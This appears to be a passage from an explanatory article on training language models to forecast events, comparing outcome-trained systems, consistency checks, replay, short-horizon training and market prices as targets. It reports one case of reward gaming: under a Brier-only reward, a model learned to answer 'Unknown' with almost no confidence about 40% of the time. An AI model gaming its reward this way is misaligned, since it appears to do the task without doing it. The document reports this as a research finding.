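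Teaching is different, because a sincere forecast of 30% implies an expected forecast of about 30% next month too, even if 30% is wrong. Training on the chain of later forecasts then rewards the wrong answer until enough outcomes arrive to correct those forecasts. Arun notes that if the model isn't yet a competent forecaster, the method becomes ordinary temporal-difference learning. The limit from sparse evidence therefore applies mainly to teaching.

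### Forecasters trained on outcomes

Developers have had more success training models on real outcomes. Three recent systems use reinforcement learning, in which a model answers the same question several times and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, OpenForecaster, a small model trained on questions written from news articles.

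| System | Size of model | Training questions | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Future-as-Label* | 32 billion parameters | 5,120 yes-or-no questions | Logarithmic score |
| OpenForecaster | 8 billion | About 52,000 open-ended and 2,000 yes-or-no questions | Correct answer plus Brier score (Brier score alone for yes-or-no) |
| AlphaBet | 106 billion | 1,028 events, forecast on 3,965 event-dates | Brier score |

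*Future-as-Label* tests its model on 293 Metaculus questions. Training reduced the Brier score from 0.247, hardly better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model gave 0.239, so the improvement did not come from averaging out noise. Training also roughly halved the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

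Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster to answer questions such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine by giving one answer and its probability. When they rewarded only the Brier score, the model learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. An extra reward for a correct answer reduced this to about 4%. The extra reward doesn't depend on the stated probability, so misstating that probability still doesn't raise the expected reward. On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it did better than DeepSeek-R1 but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B.

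In training, Ye and colleagues score forecasts of the same event on about four dates. This improved results over training on one date per event, although the extra forecasts add no new outcomes. Their full system improved the Brier score on one benchmark from 0.731 to 0.626. The benchmark's questions have several possible answers, and spreading the probability evenly scores 0.771. They split a forecaster's loss into a part from evidence it failed to find and a part from misjudging the evidence it found, and report that training reduced both. A penalty on predictable drift could not reduce the first part, because it doesn't detect ignored evidence.

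Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common version of the training method, can make forecasts of unlikely events too low. It divides each reward by the spread of rewards among the model's answers to the same question. Near a forecast of 10%, small differences between answers change the Brier score nine times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread therefore weakens the training signal from the rare cases in which the event happens. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training would push a model that correctly forecasts 10% towards about 1.2%, and then lower still. All three systems leave out the division.

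The way developers write questions can also bias the forecasts a model learns to make. *Future-as-Label* generates questions using only information available before the forecast date. Chandak and colleagues write theirs from articles that report the answer, so a question about who will take office by a certain date often reveals that somebody will. This does little harm when the model only has to name the person. But if a developer wrote earthquake questions from news reports, the training data would contain mostly faults that had ruptured, and the model would learn to forecast probabilities far above 10%.

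### Logical consistency and accuracy

Checking forecasts against outcomes takes time, so researchers have also looked for errors they can detect immediately. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one. According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found in 2023 that early language models broke such rules. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues proposed consistency checks as a standalone measure of forecasting skill and found that consistency correlated with accuracy.

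Chandak and colleagues ran ten of these checks on questions that resolve as late as 2028. They measured violations in two ways, one based on the profit a bettor could make from the contradictions (arbitrage) and one based on statistical testing (frequentist). Their detailed results show that training on outcomes reduced arbitrage violations by 15% and frequentist violations by 4%. Their main text gives 44% and 19%, which the detailed results don't support. However, the model became worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, and arbitrage violations on that check rose by 46%.

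The expected-evidence check is the closest to the martingale property. The model gives the probability of the earthquake, the probability of a high-strain report, and the probability of the earthquake given each possible report. The first should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probability of each report, just as 10% is the weighted average of 25% and 3.6% in the survey example. Violations fell by 18% on the first measure and 19% on the second. This is encouraging for long-range forecasting, but the model gave all its answers without any news arriving, and the check doesn't test whether the 10% is right.

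*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tests whether consistency makes forecasts more accurate. For each question, a language model writes related ones, such as a question about the opposite event or one about the same event with a higher threshold. GPT-5.1 forecasts each of them separately and explains its reasoning. A smaller model then reads the forecasts and explanations together and revises the probabilities. Its training penalizes a bad Brier score, inconsistency, and moving far from GPT-5.1's forecasts, in roughly equal measure. The next table compares this method with alternatives on 1,587 test questions.

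| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums to 100% | Change in violations of ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Without the explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Smallest change that makes forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 instructed to make them consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

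The inconsistency penalty made forecasts more consistent but no more accurate. Most of the gain in accuracy disappeared when the model could not read the explanations. Even without a penalty, training on outcomes removed much of the inconsistency, as it did for OpenForecaster. These results suggest that consistency is more a result of good forecasting than a cause of it.

The paper gives an example of why consistency alone achieves little. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest correction that makes these forecasts consistent sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was exactly right. Such a correction can never increase the total squared distance from the true probabilities, because those are themselves consistent,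 but it can worsen the one forecast the developer cares about.

### Training a model to match its own later answers

Kim and colleagues come closest to temporal consistency training, but their sequences are a model's repeated answers to one multiple-choice question, not forecasts made over calendar time. The model sees its earlier answers each time it answers again. Its probabilities drift over roughly the first five answers and then settle. The researchers then train the model to give the settled probabilities from the start. As in Sutton's method, only the earlier probabilities change, but this part of the training does not use the correct answers.

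The training greatly reduced the drift in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and accuracy stayed about the same. With five sample answers also in the prompt, the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 77% on a test of common sense, compared with 78% when the original model answered directly. The average calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.067 on that test, but rose from 0.125 to 0.194 on a set of science questions with one sample answer in the prompt. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct.

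A model's own answers give it no new information about which option is right. The experiment therefore shows that training can remove drift, but not that the model still responds correctly to evidence afterward, which is the harder part of the earthquake problem. Arun's post reports no experiment, and no published experiment appears to have tested temporal consistency training on questions that take decades to resolve.

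### Ways to get more signal

A developer who doesn't want to wait until 2056 has several options, which differ in whether they resolve more uncertainty, reduce noise or supply an anchor.

| Method | Does it resolve more uncertainty? | Does it reduce noise? | Does it supply an anchor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow many independent questions | Yes, in total | Yes, in averages | Only for those that resolve |
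| Choose questions expected to move | Yes, per question | No, but noise matters less | Only for those that resolve |
| Replay past periods | Yes, without waiting | No | Yes |
| Train on short questions | Yes, but only about those questions | No | Yes, for short questions |
| Average answers or compare dates further apart | Averaging does not; longer steps do, per step | Yes | No |
| Have another model judge the reasoning | No | Possibly | No |

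The most direct remedy is to follow more questions, provided the news about each one is independent. Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving as they added training questions. But it takes far more long questions to match a set of short ones. Suppose each of their 52,000 questions had been a yes-or-no question that started at 10% and ran to resolution. Resolving as much uncertainty with thirty-year questions that also started at 10% and resolved their uncertainty at an even pace would take 1.56 million question-years.

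Choosing questions well can reduce that number. In the year of its parliamentary vote, the rail tunnel question had ten times the expected movement of a typical thirty-year question at 10%. Reporting noise like GPT-5.1's would make up about 88% of the observed yearly movement on the typical question and 42% on the tunnel question. The developer must choose the questions before the news arrives. If she followed a thousand faults and kept only the questions whose forecasts had moved by more than five points, she would keep only those where an earthquake had occurred, and would train every forecast towards 100%.

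With replay, the developer doesn't have to wait for outcomes. The developer shows the model only the news up to some past date, asks for a forecast, and scores it against what happened next. Ye and colleagues used events that began after their base model was released, so it couldn't have memorized the results. The main danger is leakage. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues first selected contained the answer, and training on questions with such leaks made their model worse. To guard further against leakage, they gave the model no articles from the last month before resolution, so it never practised responding to news from just before resolution.

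Replay can cover only the period after the model's training text ends. A model whose training text ended in 2022 could replay about four years. To replay the thirty years since 1996, developers would need a capable model trained only on text written before then, and far less digital text exists from that earlier period.

Most developers therefore train on short questions and hope that the skills transfer to longer ones. The horizons in *Future-as-Label* range from days to several weeks, and *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* generates questions that resolve within three to seven days. Some skills should transfer, such as finding evidence and judging how much to trust it. Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasting also improved calibration on general knowledge and science questions. They did not measure accuracy years ahead, and their models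 became gradually less accurate over the four months of the test.

Small probabilities make it especially hard to transfer from short-term to long-term forecasts. A 10% chance of an earthquake over thirty years is about 0.007% a week. A model that forecast 0.02% each week would have only a slightly worse Brier score, but that weekly risk adds up to about 27% over thirty years. *Future-as-Label* restricts forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% to keep training stable. That is sensible for its own questions, but even the minimum, 0.1% a week, would imply a 79% chance of an earthquake over thirty years.

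Finally, developers can reward the forecasting process instead of the forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards* has a second language model grade each stretch of the forecaster's research. According to *OracleProto* (2026), the Echo system's developers describe process-based rewards for events that have not yet resolved. Such rewards are available immediately and can teach good habits, but a grader without access to the outcome can't tell a correct forecast from a persuasive one, as happened with Arun's Requiem.

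### Market prices as targets

A prediction market also produces a price long before the outcome is known. In the University of Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trains small models to match the prices of the 512 most traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket. Levy illustrates the advantage with a die. The right forecast for rolling a six is 1/6, but a model scored on a single roll scores higher by forecasting 0 when no six comes up and 1 when one does. A target price near 1/6 would reward the right forecast whatever the roll.

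To test how much random outcomes hurt training, Levy used school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version rewarded the model for the correct answer. Another scored it against a random outcome, so an answer of 40 became 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise. In one run, the model learned almost as well from the random outcomes as from the correct answers. In a second run with different random draws, it did little better than a model rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly.

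On the market questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up closer to the prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model. This comparison measures agreement with the market, so it doesn't show that the small model predicts events better. Levy also attributes the weaker results of earlier outcome-trained models to the randomness of outcomes, but the later success of *Future-as-Label* and OpenForecaster shows that larger models and more questions can overcome that randomness.

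The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Which is better depends on the size of the bias. Suppose prices for a certain type of question are always 3 percentage points too high, and the true probability is 10%. The average of 100 outcomes has a standard error of 3 points, so prices are the better guide until there are more than 100 outcomes. A model trained only to match prices would keep the 3-point error however many questions it was trained on.

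Prices can also serve as the later forecasts in a chain, with the model training today's forecast towards next month's price. Prices have an advantage over the model's own forecasts because traders use evidence that the model may not have found. Random trading noise makes each target less precise but averages out over many questions, while overreaction may not. If the price were correct at 10 cents and traders then reacted 20% too strongly to the strain survey, the average price afterwards would be 10.8 cents, and the model would learn to forecast 10.8%.

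On thirty-year questions, the interest that traders forgo is a bigger problem than overreaction. A model trained on the 3-cent price from the earlier example would learn to forecast 3% when the true probability was 10%, unless the developer corrected for the forgone interest.
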